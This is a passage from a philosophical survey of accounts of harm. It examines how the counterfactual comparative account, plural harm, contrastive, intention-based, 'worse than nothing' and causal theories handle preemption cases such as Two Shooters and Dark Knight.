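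Feit and Jedenheim Edling could also deny that benefit mirrors harm. Carlson and colleagues reply that CCA is exactly as plausible for benefit as for harm, so dropping half of it to avoid one case would be ad hoc.

The minimal account gets Painkillers right because it doesn't combine harms, and it counts the pair of pills only as a benefit. It fails in Deadly Mixture for the same reason. Removing either injection would have saved Z, so the pair isn't minimal, and the account implies that each injection harms Z but that the two don't harm Z together. The case of the two cut brakes is similar. Both cases look like clearer examples of harming together than Two Shooters does, since neither act would have done anything without the other.

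Jedenheim Edling suggests a defence of the minimal approach, though he doesn't rely on it himself. On this defence, people who think that the pair of injections does harm may be confusing the pair with the individual injections, each of which does. Carlson and colleagues reply that a mosquito bite and an insulting remark also each harm a person, but nobody feels that they harm the person together. The defence can't explain how the injections differ from these. So it is Feit's rule for combining harms that gives the right answer in Deadly Mixture and the wrong one in Painkillers.

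In Late Shooter, all the definitions imply that X and Y harm Z together, although Z was dead before Y fired. Without X's shot, Y would have killed Z; without Y's shot, Z would still have died from X's; without both, Z would have lived. The pair is therefore minimal, and it also passes Jedenheim-Edling's test. Membership in a harmful group was supposed to be close enough to harming to satisfy the intuition about each of the two shooters. But if someone who shoots a corpse is also a member, we can infer little from membership about what a person did to the victim.

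The rows for Two Shooters and Late Shooter are identical in the table, so a definition based only on which absences would have left the victim better off can't distinguish the two cases. New Plural Harm is based on more than this, but it does worse in one respect. Suppose X shoots Z dead, the corpse is frozen at −30 degrees Celsius, and Y later warms it to −29. In the nearest world where Y warms the corpse but X never fired, something else has killed Z. Z would therefore have been no better off if only one of the acts had been absent, but would have lived if both had been. New Plural Harm thus implies that the two acts together harm Z.

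Carlson and colleagues conclude that to harm someone is to negatively affect their well-being, and that no set of claims about what would have happened captures this. This view explains why the blackbird doesn't belong with the shooters and why the two injections belong together. But to settle harder cases, it needs an account of what it is to negatively affect someone's well-being.

### Backups that never act

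In Late Shooter the backup fires, but the second bicycle thief stays at home, so it isn't obvious what could join the first theft in a harmful group. Feit holds that facts about what would have happened depend on facts about what did happen, and he looks for the group's other members in what actually happened. In the bicycle case, the natural candidate is the second thief's decision to steal the bicycle. The second thief would have taken it if the first theft hadn't happened, and the first thief would still have taken it without the second thief's decision. If neither the theft nor the decision had occurred, the owner would have kept the bicycle. The theft and the decision therefore harm the owner together.

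For Dark Knight, where the attacker chokes someone he would otherwise have dismembered, Feit groups the choking with the attacker's state of mind, perhaps his feelings of rage. Johansson and Risberg argued in 2019 that this doesn't work, as Jedenheim Edling recounts. If the attacker would have left the victim alone without those feelings, their absence alone would have spared the victim, so the group isn't minimal. If he would still have attacked without them, some further hostility must explain why, and that hostility would probably have left the victim just as badly off had the choking and the feelings both been absent. Adding the hostility to the group doesn't help either, because its absence alone would have spared the victim.

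Jedenheim Edling's definition works better on the first alternative. If the choking occurs without the rage, the victim is still choked. If the rage occurs without the choking, the victim is dismembered, and if neither occurs, the victim is unhurt. He argues that his definition also works on the second alternative.

Feit accepts that the choking does no harm by itself. He compares it to torturing someone to prevent a third person from torturing them more severely, and thinks the only embarrassing verdict would be that there was no harm at all. Johansson and Risberg reply that the attacker could have left the victim alone, and that the comparison is plausible only if the torturer had no better way to prevent the worse torture.

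The same difficulty returned when Feit used plural harm and benefit to answer another objection to CCA. The objection involves four buttons that would give you a welfare of 100, 90, −90 and −100. If you press the second, you would otherwise have pressed the first, so on CCA the press harms you. If you were to press the third, you would otherwise have pressed the fourth, so that press would benefit you. Yet the harmful press leaves you 180 better off than the beneficial one would. In *How Harms Can Be Better than Benefits*, Feit (2022) accepts this result and tries to explain why it looks wrong. He suggests that pressing the second button also belongs to a group of events that together benefit you, such as the press and your liking for the first button's position. If neither had occurred, you would have pressed one of the bad buttons.

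Carlson, Johansson and Risberg replied in *Benefits are Better than Harms* (2024). Suppose the two good buttons are on the left, and you like the first button's position only because you prefer to use your left hand. Without that preference you would have pressed a bad button, so the preference benefits you by itself, and a group that also includes the press isn't minimal. The attacker's rage raised the same problem. The state of mind that explains what a person would otherwise have done often makes the whole difference by itself, and then the minimal group doesn't include the act.

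They add that a group can meet the definition and still be irrelevant. Suppose you would die unless you either pressed the second button or whistled, and you are whistling anyway. Pressing and whistling then form a beneficial pair. But anyone who found it odd to call the press a harm would find it no less odd after learning this.

### Whether the pair makes a difference

Petersson argues that even the pair of shots makes no difference, because without the pair one shot would still have been fired. If so, defenders of plural harm would have to give up the idea that harming makes a difference for the worse.

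A defender can reply that this idea doesn't settle how to treat pairs. A single event can be absent in only one way, but a pair can be absent because one event is missing or because both are. Feit's definitions use the absence of both, which is reasonable if a plurality is nothing more than its events, since Petersson's comparison leaves one of those events in place. The two readings also do well in different cases. In Deadly Mixture, if the injections had not both occurred, one would have been missing and Z would have lived, so on Petersson's reading the pair makes a difference. The minimal account fails to count that harm but counts the one in Two Shooters, and Petersson's reading does the reverse.

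The reply leaves Feit needing to explain why he treats pairs of events differently from single events. For a single event he uses the closest world, but for a pair his definitions use a world in which both shots are missing, even though a world in which only one is missing is closer.

Feit has kept both CCA and plural harm. His *Bad Things* (2023) gives an account of plural harm that also covers how great a harm is and when the victim suffers it. According to the abstract in the University at Buffalo's *Oxford University Press to publish book by Neil Feit*, he argues that our reasons against harming others are relatively weak in themselves and strong only when the others have a legitimate interest in our behaviour. If that is right, it matters less that neither shot individually does harm, because the main objection to firing would be that the victim has a legitimate interest in what each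 gunman does.

### Setting aside free choices

Petersson's comparison relies on what the other shooter would have chosen to do. Thieme (2025), in *Actualism and Joint Harm*, argues that theories of harm shouldn't hold such choices fixed. Thieme draws on a dispute about what people ought to do. Suppose a professor could accept a request for a review and write it, but would in fact put it off forever. Actualists hold fixed what the professor would freely do later and conclude that the professor should decline, while possibilists don't hold it fixed and conclude that the professor should accept and write the review. Thieme thinks that the leading accounts of harm are actualist and therefore face a number of objections that a possibilist account avoids.

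The professor's case and Dark Knight each concern one person's choices. A possibilist can say that the attacker was free to leave the victim alone, and that his readiness to do worse doesn't make the choking harmless. The case of the two assassins is harder, because each controls only one gun and the possibilist idea could apply to them in two ways.

A possibilist might point out that both assassins could have held their fire. One would have fired if the other had not, but the possibilist doesn't hold this fixed, because it is a fact about their free choices. Compared with neither firing, the two shots together leave the victim worse off by 100. This would answer Petersson, but each shot taken alone would still do no harm, since neither assassin could make the other hold fire.

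A stronger version would also set aside the second assassin's choice when judging the first assassin's shot. It would compare the shot with a world where neither assassin fires, so each shot would harm the victim by 100. That matches intuition, but the same rule wrongly implies that locking the door against a murderer doesn't benefit the people inside, because it sets aside the fact that the murderer would otherwise have chosen to come in. Neither version helps with Batman's heart attack, because once the cannonball is in the air there is no free choice left to set aside.

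## The view that the act should be compared with a different alternative

Several philosophers keep CCA's idea that harming people means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, but change what "otherwise" refers to. The case they most want to get right is Dark Knight, which Alastair Norcross published in 2005. Phil, a philosopher, offends the basketball coach Bobby Knight, and Knight chokes him. Knight has been learning to manage his anger, and if he had not choked Phil, he would have dismembered him. In the original version, which Immerman quotes in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* (2022), the choking partly crushes the victim's windpipe and permanently damages the voicebox.

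Suppose Phil's welfare is 100 if Knight leaves him alone, 60 if Knight chokes him and 0 if Knight dismembers him. Without the choking, Phil's welfare would have been 0, so on CCA the harm of the choking is 0 − 60 = −60, which is a benefit of 60.

This case is harder for CCA than Two Shooters, where the account implies only that each shot makes no difference. A defender can add that the victim in Two Shooters had no reason to care whether one shooter held fire, since the other would have killed him anyway. But as Hanna points out, Phil has good reason to wish that Knight had not choked him, whatever Knight would have done instead, because Knight could have left him alone. There is also no second attacker whose act might share in the harm. And a defender who says that the choking was wrong but harmless must also accept that it did Phil good.

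The problem also arises without sudden rage. Douglas and Devolder (2022), in *Gene Editing, Identity and Benefit*, describe two sadistic parents who plan to edit an embryo so that their child will have a severe disease. They restrain themselves and give her mild hay fever instead. On CCA the editing benefits the child. Conversely, in an example from Immerman, someone cheers up a sad friend with kind words, but would otherwise have taken her out for a meal, which would have cheered her up more. On CCA the kind words harm her.

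Each of the proposals below keeps the subtraction but puts another number in place of the first 0.

### The alternative that people have in mind

Norcross makes the comparison depend on the conversation in which the question of harm comes up. According to the definition Eggleston takes from Norcross's *Morality by Degrees* (2020), an act harms a person if and only if the person is worse off because of it than they would have been had the agent performed the appropriate alternative. Which alternative is appropriate depends largely on salience, meaning how much the people talking have that alternative in mind.

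Norcross imagines that his father writes a will leaving him half the estate. Without a will he would have inherited everything, but he has been a bad son and deserves nothing. In a conversation about his plans for the whole estate, it is true to say that the will harmed him, while in a conversation about how he treated his father, it is true to say that it benefited him.

In most conversations about Dark Knight, the salient alternative is that Knight leaves Phil alone, so the choking is a harm of 100 − 60 = 40. Knight's anger-management teachers might instead have the dismemberment in mind, and could then truly say that the choking benefited Phil. In Two Shooters, if the salient alternative is that the first shooter holds his fire, the victim still dies and the shot does no harm. If the conversation is about how the first shooter might have pushed the victim to safety, the shot is harmful,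 but by the same definition standing idly by would be just as harmful.

Immerman objects that telling the story of Dark Knight requires mentioning the dismemberment, which makes it salient, yet listeners still judge that the choking harmed Phil. If the dismemberment is the appropriate alternative in that conversation, the account wrongly implies that the choking didn't harm Phil. If it isn't, Norcross needs to explain why not, but he declines to give a detailed account of how the conversation determines which alternative is appropriate.

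According to Hanna, Norcross accepts a more serious drawback of his view: harm can't play a fundamental role in ethical theory, and judgements of harm add nothing distinctive to people's reasons for action. On his view, whether an act is harmful depends on what people are discussing, and what someone ought to do presumably doesn't. Norcross doesn't regard this as a defeat, because he thinks consequentialists should also stop dividing acts into right and wrong and simply rank them as better or worse. The basic facts about Phil are then that the choking was worse for him than being left alone and better for him than dismemberment, and nothing further settles whether it "really" harmed him.

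Eggleston thinks that Norcross's account misdescribes how people use the word "harm". It implies that someone could truthfully say, "Yesterday I called the act a harming, and what I said was true, but the act was not a harming." To Eggleston this sounds as false as saying that "the act was done in Colorado" was true yesterday although the act was not done in Colorado. People understand that what "I" and "here" refer to depends on who is speaking, but nobody seems to treat "harm" this way. Norcross replies that whole communities have been wrong about gods and about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning released. Eggleston answers that people are more likely to be mistaken about what exists than about how their own words work.

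Eggleston's objection counts against Norcross's claim about the word "harm" but not against the ranking of outcomes. Norcross could drop that claim and say that the word refers to nothing, which is close to Bradley's advice to do without the notion of harm.

A related view makes harm a relation between two acts, so that the choking harms Phil compared with leaving him alone and benefits him compared with dismembering him. This view doesn't need a theory of conversation. But as Immerman says, it implies that almost every act harms someone compared with some alternative, so that giving a hundred dollars to a person in need is a harm compared with giving two hundred.

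### Removing every similar event

Hanna reports a principle that Hanser discussed as a way to count events like Batman's heart attack as overall harms. On this principle, an event overall harms a person if and only if it makes them worse off than they would have been had neither it nor any relevantly similar event occurred.

If choking and dismemberment are relevantly similar, we compare what happens in Dark Knight with a world where Knight does neither, so the choking is a harm of 40. In Two Shooters, the two shots are as similar as events can be. Removing both leaves the victim with 100, so each shot is a harm of 100. The principle can also cover the heart attack if a heart attack and a flaming cannonball count as similar.

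Hanser doubted that anyone could say which events are relevantly similar without already having an account of harm. In an example from Immerman, a passer-by drags a pedestrian out of the path of a drunk driver, dislocating her shoulder. The pull and the collision are both violent impacts on her body. If they count as similar, we compare the rescue with a world where neither happens, and the rescue counts as harming her. The obvious way to distinguish them is that the collision would have harmed her and the pull helped her, but that is what we were using the principle to find out.

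Late Shooter, in which the second gunman fires into a corpse, raises another problem. The two shots are similar, and the victim would have lived if neither gunman had fired. If the principle only compares levels of welfare, it therefore implies that the second gunman harmed a man who was already dead. The principle can avoid this only if "makes that person worse off" means that the event causes the damage, but then it is no longer purely a comparison.

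### The attacker's basic intention

Hanna thinks similarity can be defined without circularity, at least for free acts. Hanna keeps CCA for events that are not acts and adds a second rule, CCA+. Under CCA+, an agent's free act overall harms S if and only if S is better off in the closest world where the agent freely does nothing of that type than S is as a result of the act. The type depends on the agent's intention.

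Two reasons support using this comparison in Dark Knight. The first is that choking Phil and dismembering him are two ways for Knight to do the same thing, hurt Phil. The second is that Knight was free to do neither. This second reason assumes that people who act freely could have acted otherwise. Hanna accepts this without defending it, and says that if it is false, CCA's original verdict on Dark Knight is correct. That verdict is also correct if Knight has lost control. Hanna compares this situation to that of someone who is turning into the Hulk and can avoid smashing a bystander only by roughly locking the bystander in a basement.

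People usually act with several intentions, which is a serious problem for the rule. Knight intended to hurt Phil, but he also intended to restrain himself. If he had not restrained himself at all, Phil would have lost his limbs, so the choking is a benefit as an act of restraint but a harm as an attempt to hurt Phil. Hanna therefore classifies acts only by the agent's fundamental intentions, those that take priority in motivating the agent. The intention to hurt Phil explains why Knight chokes him, why he would otherwise have dismembered him, and why his restraint stops where it does, while the intention to restrain himself doesn't explain all three.

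So Hanna's rule makes the choking a harm of 40. It doesn't change the result in Two Shooters, because it removes only the first shooter's attempts to kill, and the second shooter still fires.

Hanna's rule has trouble when the worse act would have had a different motive. Immerman supposes that Knight has the delusion that hitting people with a baseball bat makes them better. If Knight had not acted on an intention to hurt Phil, he would have tried to help him by hitting him with the bat, and Phil would have been even worse off. The rule therefore implies that the choking did Phil no overall harm.

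Hanna discusses a case with the same structure. Knight wants to steal Phil's savings, and knows that he will refrain only if he kicks Phil first, because he will then feel sorry for Phil. He kicks Phil to stop himself from stealing. Hanna offers two possible descriptions of the case. Knight may now lack control over what he will freely do later, in which case the kick benefits Phil, just as it would if it were the only way to stop a different thief. Or Knight may simply be unwilling to leave Phil's money alone unless he can kick him. In that case, his fundamental intention is to steal from Phil or kick him, and if he had not acted on it, he would have done neither.

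The first description treats Knight's later choice as a fixed fact, as an actualist would but a possibilist would not. The second has a different weakness, which is that any two motives can be joined by "or". Without an independent test for when a person's basic intention has this form, Hanna can always find an intention that gives the desired verdict. The deluded Knight is a hard case for both descriptions, since he can control his arms and his two motives have little in common.

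Having one rule for acts and another for events also produces strange combinations. Suppose Knight throws a chair at Phil and hits him, but would have dismembered him if the chair had missed. The throw is a harm under CCA+, the rule for acts, while the chair's hitting Phil is a benefit under CCA, the rule for events. Hanna accepts both verdicts, because the impact prevents the dismemberment and the throw doesn't. If the thrower is an expert who never misses, however, Hanna treats the chair's flight as part of the act, so the impact is a harm too. Whether the impact harmed Phil can therefore depend on how good Knight's aim is.

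### Doing nothing

A simpler proposal is to compare the act with the agent's doing nothing. Eggleston arrives at this while defending what he calls the standard account. Following Norcross, he distinguishes three readings of "if the act had not been performed": the agent is inactive, the agent is absent, or things go as they do in the closest possible world without the act. He concedes that Dark Knight refutes the last reading, which is how defenders of CCA usually understand it, and defends the other two equally. On either of those readings, Knight leaves Phil alone, so the choking is a harm of 40.

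Norcross rejects these readings because of a case with a hundred buttons. If the agent presses none of them, a victim will suffer excruciating agony. Button 99 reduces the agony slightly, button 98 reduces it slightly more, and so on down to button 0, which prevents it. The agent presses 99. This benefits the victim compared with the agent's inactivity or absence, but Norcross finds it obvious that it harms him. Eggleston replies that the act is a very small benefit from someone who deserves severe criticism for not giving a larger one. He also reverses the case, so that a man will enjoy extreme pleasure if nobody presses anything, and button 99 takes a little of it away. Pressing 99 seems to harm the man slightly, even though the agent could have taken all of it away.

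Eggleston also adds eleven buttons to the original case, most of which would make the agony worse. If pressing 99 was a harm before, it is odd that adding buttons nobody touches should make it a benefit. The inactive and absent readings have an advantage over Norcross's account here, because they count pressing 99 as a slight benefit in both versions.

Immerman develops the same idea into the worse than nothing account. In the formulation that Johansson and Risberg discuss, A's doing x harms B if and only if it leaves B worse off than B would have been had A done nothing to B during that time. This account gives the intuitive verdict on Dark Knight and on the kind words, which leave the friend better off than silence would have. It also gives the intuitive verdict on the deluded Knight, because he would not have swung a bat if he had done nothing.

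Immerman's account also separates harming from failing to benefit. If Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then keeps them, CCA can count his change of mind as a harm. Immerman's account doesn't, since Robin is no worse off than if Batman had done nothing to him. But the account also implies that neglect isn't a harm. A man who adopts a dog and then ignores it seems only to have failed to benefit it. Immerman accepts this and says that some failures to benefit are far worse than some harms, especially when the person has taken on a duty of care.

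Johansson and Risberg first attacked Immerman's account in 2023 with a case about two brothers. Phil asks Bobby Knight the way to the library, and Bobby chokes him. Bobby would otherwise have given him correct directions. If Bobby had done nothing, Phil would have wandered into the wrong building, where Billy Knight would have choked him. Immerman's account implies that Bobby did not harm Phil, whereas CCA, unusually for such cases, implies that he did. Johansson and Risberg now admit that Immerman's verdict is defensible here, because Phil was already headed for a choking that did not depend on Bobby.

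Their 2025 objection concerns people who do two things at once. Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. If Alexander had not sung, he would still have kicked Brian. In a second case, Alexandra kicks Brianna less hard while singing her an even nicer song. If Alexandra had not kicked Brianna, she would still have sung. Suppose the hard kick lowers Brian's welfare by 50 units and the nice song raises it by 20, while the softer kick lowers Brianna's welfare by 20 and the nicer song raises it by 50.

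| Act in question | Actual welfare | Without that act | If the agent had done nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's song | −30 | −50 | 0 |
| Alexandra's kick | 30 | 50 | 0 |

On CCA the song is a benefit of 20 and the kick is a harm of 20, as they should be. On the worse than nothing account the song is a harm of 30, because a completely inactive Alexander would not have kicked Brian. Alexandra's kick does no harm on this account, and is a benefit of 30 if benefit works in the same way. Johansson and Risberg call these results absurd. Eggleston's two readings give the same results, since an inactive or absent Alexander doesn't kick anyone.

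They consider several repairs. One is to ask only whether Alexandra harms Brianna, or whether her total effect on Brianna is harmful. They reply that people harm others by doing things that harm them, so the question about the individual kick comes first. Another repair is to compare the song with a world where Alexander neither sings nor does anything instead of singing. He might still kick Brian in that world. But suppose he wants only to show off his ability to do two things at once. Then he would not kick Brian either, and on this comparison the song again counts as a harm.

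The last repair compares a world where the agent does only the act in question with a world where the agent does nothing. This gives the right results for the song and the kick. It fails when someone injects a person with two chemicals that together cause great pleasure, though either alone would cause great pain. Each injection then counts as a harm, even though the person feels only pleasure.

The show-off case is also a problem for Hanna. If Alexander's fundamental intention is to demonstrate that he can do two things at once, then the song and the kick both belong to the type of act that CCA+ removes. Without any act of that type, Brian would have had 0 instead of −30, so CCA+ implies that the song harms him by 30.

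### Lives worth wanting

Thieme (2024), in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, traces CCA's problems to the usually unstated assumption that every act should be compared with its own absence, however the act is described. Knight's act can be described as "choking Phil" or, less specifically, as "attacking Phil". If Knight had not choked Phil, Knight would have dismembered him, but if Knight had not attacked Phil at all, Phil would have been fine.

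Fred Feldman had earlier suggested focusing on the broader description in cases like this. Immerman objects that this suggestion counts the attack as a harm but still denies that the choking is one. Thieme's account gives the narrower act the same status as the broader one, and specifies which broader act matters.

Thieme explains it with a patient, Arya, who must take one of three drugs. The red drug would cure her. One blue drug would leave her with a life not worth living, and the other would leave her with an even worse one. Arya likes blue and takes the less bad blue drug. She would otherwise have taken the worse one. CCA therefore implies that her choice benefits her.

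1. List the outcomes that the agent's available acts could bring about.
2. Divide them by asking whether the person's life in each is close enough to the best available one to be worth wanting. An outcome passes if it is more similar to the best outcome than to the worst in how the person fares. Lifetime welfare matters most, but rises and falls in welfare count as well.
3. Find the pair of broad acts that matches this division. Thieme calls it the coarse alternative set.

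An act overall harms a person if and only if there is such a pair and the act is a way of performing the member that leaves the person worse off. It overall benefits the person if and only if it is a way of performing the better member. If every available outcome is equally good for the person, no such pair exists, so every act is neutral. For Arya, the pair is "take the red drug" and "take a blue drug". Taking the less bad blue drug is a way of taking a blue drug, so it harms her.

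In Thieme's version of Dark Knight, Jill punches Jack, a movie star, and disfigures him. She could have left him alone, but if she hadn't punched him, she would have shot him dead. The punch ruins his career, so Thieme groups Jack's life after the punch with his early death. The comparison is then between "leave Jack alone" and "punch or shoot Jack", which makes the punch a harm. The account also covers a man who kills someone with a bullet and a bomb at once. Shooting is a way of "shooting or bombing", so the shot harms the victim even though the bomb would have killed him anyway.

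It is less clear what the account implies about Norcross's original case. With the numbers used above, 60 is closer to 100 than to 0, so if we judge by lifetime welfare alone, the choking belongs with the life in which Knight leaves Phil alone, and the account makes it a benefit. Thieme could reply that the attack and the decline in Phil's welfare make the choking more like the dismemberment. But this reply weakens as the injury gets milder. Suppose that Jill only slaps Jack, when she could also have left him alone or shot him. A slap hardly changes how his life goes, so the pair becomes "leave alone or slap" and "shoot", and the account counts the slap as a benefit. It does so even if Jill would otherwise have left him alone, since it no longer depends on what she would have done.

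Thieme accepts a verdict of this kind for an investor called Claire. She could keep her current holdings and go on living well, but she buys into a company and loses a little, when other purchases would have ruined her. According to Thieme, the purchase benefits her. He allows that "worth wanting" is vague and that other people may set a stricter standard. A standard strict enough to exclude the slap would probably exclude Claire's purchase as well, and it couldn't be defined only by whether an outcome is closer to the best or the worst. Most people who can slap someone could also do something terrible to them, so this problem also arises in ordinary cases.

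### Whether every repair must fail

In the passage that Immerman quotes, Johansson and Risberg conclude from the failure of the repairs they examined in 2019 that the preemption problem recurs systematically, even for versions of the account designed to avoid it. They say this suggests, but does not prove, that philosophers should abandon the counterfactual account instead of adding further clauses to it.

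Immerman's baseball bat example, which resembles one of their criticisms of Hanna, shows how the problem comes back. Under a repair, we ignore certain worse things that the agent would otherwise have done. A critic then changes the story so that the agent would have done something worse that the repair doesn't cover. Under Hanna's rule, we ignore acts with the same intention, so the critic adds an act with a different one. Under Immerman's rule, we ignore everything the agent would have done, so in the case of the two brothers the worse act had to come from someone else.

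This method does not work against Thieme. Knight's swing of the bat would leave Phil badly off, so it belongs with the dismemberment whatever Knight's motive is. The better member of the pair always contains better outcomes than the worse one, so the verdict can't depend on what the agent would have done next. The slap is a different kind of counterexample, which arises because Thieme's account depends on everything the agent could have done, including things that were never likely.

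Thieme has since become more pessimistic about this approach. In his 2026 paper on what grounds a harm, he argues that no version of the counterfactual account adequately answers the challenge he raises there.

### When the backup is someone or something else

Most of these repairs were designed for cases in which the agent would otherwise have done something worse. They help much less when another person or a natural event would have done the damage.

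| Comparison | Choking in Dark Knight | One shot in Two Shooters | Batman's heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, closest world | Benefit | No harm | No harm, pain aside |
| Norcross's salient alternative | Harm in most conversations | No harm if the alternative is holding fire | Definition covers acts only |
| No similar events (the principle Hanser discussed) | Harm | Harm | Harm if the cannonball counts as similar |
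| Hanna's rule for free acts | Harm | No harm | CCA still applies |
| Immerman's doing nothing | Harm | No harm | No harm, pain aside |
| Thieme's coarse alternatives | Depends on how bad the choking is | Neutral if the only choice is whether to fire | Account covers acts only |

Only the principle about similar events gives the intuitive verdict in all three columns, because it removes things the agent had no control over. The other principles change what we suppose about one agent, which isn't enough in Two Shooters, since the victim dies whether the first shooter fires, does nothing or was never there. Thieme thinks his account can be extended to events and to what several people do, but leaves this for later work.

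Two gangsters from rival organisations have orders to kill the same politician, and one of them does it, knowing that the other would have done it otherwise. On Immerman's account, this killing doesn't harm the politician. Immerman argues that this verdict is right by comparing the case with one in which a rescuer pushes a pedestrian out of the path of one car and into the path of another, which kills her. She would have died anyway, and Immerman thinks that the push neither harms nor benefits her. If so, it is hard to see how the gangster's act could harm the politician. Immerman adds that when several people act, their acts may still be harmful as a set, which is a version of plural harm.

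Immerman also argues from small differences. Suppose that a killer is about to shoot someone, and another person kills the victim first in a slightly less painful way. Immerman thinks that the second person does no harm, and supports this by noting that many philosophers consider assisted suicide acceptable. It would then be very strange if killing the victim in exactly the way the killer would have did enormous harm, when a slightly less painful killing does none. Someone who accepts that the less painful killing does no harm should therefore accept Immerman's conclusion. But the comparison with assisted suicide gives little support to that judgement, because a patient who asks for help to die has consented and the victim hasn't.

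## The view that harming is causing something bad, not leaving someone worse off

Changing the assumption about what an attacker would otherwise have done doesn't help when another person or a natural event would have done the same damage. A more radical response is to ask what the act caused instead of how the victim would have fared without it. Assassin A's bullet kills the dictator, even if assassin B was also ready to fire. If harming people means causing something bad for them, then A harms the dictator and B doesn't.

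Causal accounts of harm share a structure that Beckers and colleagues take from Carlson, Johansson and Risberg. An event harms a person if and only if there is a state of affairs such that

1. the event causes that state, and
2. the state is a harm for the person.

The causal condition alone settles several cases that other accounts get wrong. The second bicycle thief, who stays at home, causes no loss. The cannonball that reaches Batman's dead body doesn't kill him. In Late Shooter, the man who fires into a corpse doesn't cause the death, so he isn't one of the people who harmed the victim, although the theories of plural harm count him as one.

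Two Shooters is less straightforward because a causal account counts each shot as harmful only if it causes the death, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. The account also needs a theory of causation that handles preemption, because on the but-for test an act doesn't cause the damage if a backup would have done the same damage.

### States that are bad in themselves

A backup cause can affect a verdict about harm only if the verdict rests on a comparison, so one option is to define harm without one. Seana Shiffrin does this. According to Rabenberg's *Harm* (2015), she holds that a harm is a state that severely clashes with a person's will or is severely cut off from it, regardless of how the person fared before or would otherwise have fared. Elizabeth Harman has a broader view, on which to harm people is to cause them to be in a bad state.

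Rabenberg objects that Shiffrin's condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. Mice can be harmed, though they probably have no wills. A parent who orders a child to stop playing in the mud thwarts the child's will without harming the child.

Replacing the clash with "a bad state" avoids these objections but leaves others. A brain injury that reduces a genius to average intelligence harms them, yet average intelligence isn't a bad state. Conversely, Rabenberg imagines a sorcerer who gives someone a new arm to replace one that was torn off, but the new arm hurts when raised and often falls asleep. The sorcerer has caused the person to have a defective arm, but hasn't harmed them. Harman responds to cases of partial improvement by saying that the helper only causes the person not to be in a worse state. That reply fits a doctor who reduces a fever better than a sorcerer who supplies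 an arm.

In the painless version of Two Shooters, this approach gives the wrong answer for a different reason than the counterfactual account does. Johansson and Risberg point out in *A Simple Analysis of Harm* (2022) that killing someone painlessly normally causes no state that is bad in itself, because on the usual view being dead is not bad in itself. So neither shot harms the victim, and a single painless shot with no second gunman wouldn't either. Batman's heart attack is a harm because it hurts, and it is the same harm whether a cannonball is about to hit him or he would otherwise have lived for decades. The backup doesn't affect these verdicts because they don't depend on how many years of life the victim loses.

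A defender could add early death to a list of bad states. Each shot and the heart attack would then count as harms, provided that each causes an early death. But an early death is presumably bad because of the life it takes away, and a theory that explains this still needs a comparison.

### States the person would be better off without

In the simplest version of the causal-counterfactual account, an event harms a person if and only if it causes a state such that the person would have been better off without that state. CCA instead considers whether the person would have been better off without the event itself.

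In Two Shooters, the two accounts replace different equations. On CCA, we set A, the first shot, to 0, and the victim's welfare stays at 0. On the causal-counterfactual account, we leave both shots in place and set D, the death, to 0, which gives a welfare of 100. If each shot caused the death, each harmed the victim, and if we measure the harm by this difference in welfare, it is 100 for each shot. The two harms sum to 200 for a single death, as they did for the two cut brakes on CCA.

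In Heart Attack, the backup cause can still affect the measured size of the harm. The heart attack causes Batman to be dead just before the cannonball arrives. If he had not been dead then, the cannonball would have killed him a moment later, so he would have gained almost nothing. But the heart attack also causes him to be dead an hour later. For him to be alive then, the cannonball must also have failed to kill him, and he would have had most of his remaining years. The account can count the heart attack as a harm because only one state has to pass the test. The size of the harm, however, depends on which state is used, and only the comparison that already rules out death by the cannonball gives the intuitive answer.

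The same choice arises in Tear Gas, a milder case like Dark Knight that Johansson and Risberg use. The Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. He could have sprayed neither, but he would have sprayed both if he had not sprayed just one. So Batman would have had tear gas in both eyes if he had not had it in exactly one, but he would have been fine if he had not had it in at least one.

Being free to choose a broad state helps in these cases but makes some good deeds count as harmful. In *Causal Accounts of Harming* (2021), Carlson, Johansson and Risberg criticise several versions of the approach. In the case Many Friends, a hundred fans queue to cure Batman of a disease, and only one of them may give him a pill. Any of the first ninety-nine pills would raise him to the same moderately high level of welfare. The hundredth also tastes of strawberries and would raise him slightly higher.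 The first fan gives him a pill, but otherwise the second would have.

The first pill plainly doesn't harm Batman. But it causes him to be at the moderately high level. According to Johansson and Risberg, in the nearest world where he isn't at that level, he gets the strawberry pill. He is better off there, so the account implies that the first fan harmed him.

A defender can block this result by holding the past fixed, as Lewis's standard reading of counterfactuals does. If Batman had not been at the moderately high level, the pill he had already swallowed would have failed, and he would have stayed ill. Johansson and Risberg doubt that this reading is right for every version of the story. They add that a strict ban on backward reasoning would undermine one of the main examples used to support causal accounts over CCA. In that example, an all-knowing being believes that Robin is in pain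 and would have lacked the belief only if Robin had felt no pain. CCA then implies that the belief harms Robin. Under the ban, CCA would not imply this, and the causal account would lose its advantage.

In Judith Jarvis Thomson's version, an event harms someone only if it causes a worse state and, by the same means, prevents a better one. She leaves causation to intuition. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, observes that this protects her account from preemption cases but makes it explain less, since intuition then decides who caused the harm. Intuition may support claims of prevention less clearly than claims of causation. People readily agree that the heart attack killed Batman, but it is less obvious that the heart attack prevented him from enjoying the next ten years, since the cannonball would have done so anyway.

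LSE's summary of Wingårdh's paper classifies views of this kind as counterfactual accounts, because harm still depends on whether the person would have been better off without the event or a state that it caused.

### Harm compared with a stated alternative

Thomas Bontly and Northcott make the alternatives explicit. On Bontly's definition, as Beckers and colleagues give it, an event harms a person if and only if the event rather than some contrast event causes one state rather than another, and the person is worse off in the first state than in the second. Northcott's definition is similar, and he bases his argument for it on how causal claims work in general. It sounds right to say that Socrates came to harm because he sipped hemlock rather than wine, but wrong to say that he came to harm because he sipped hemlock rather than guzzling it.

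Contrasts also help explain harm by omission. In Northcott's example, he asks a friend to water his plants while he is away, and the friend forgets. The Queen of England doesn't water them either. The plants would have survived if either had done so, but only the friend seems to have harmed Northcott. His explanation is that people naturally compare what happened with the friend watering the plants, and never think of comparing it with the Queen doing so.

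Dark Knight is not a problem for Northcott's account, because the verdict can vary with the contrast. The same is true of Norcross's theory, which Northcott acknowledges as the closest precursor of his own. Like Norcross, he concludes that without a choice of contrasts there is no fact about whether someone has suffered harm, although the answer is objective once the contrasts are chosen.

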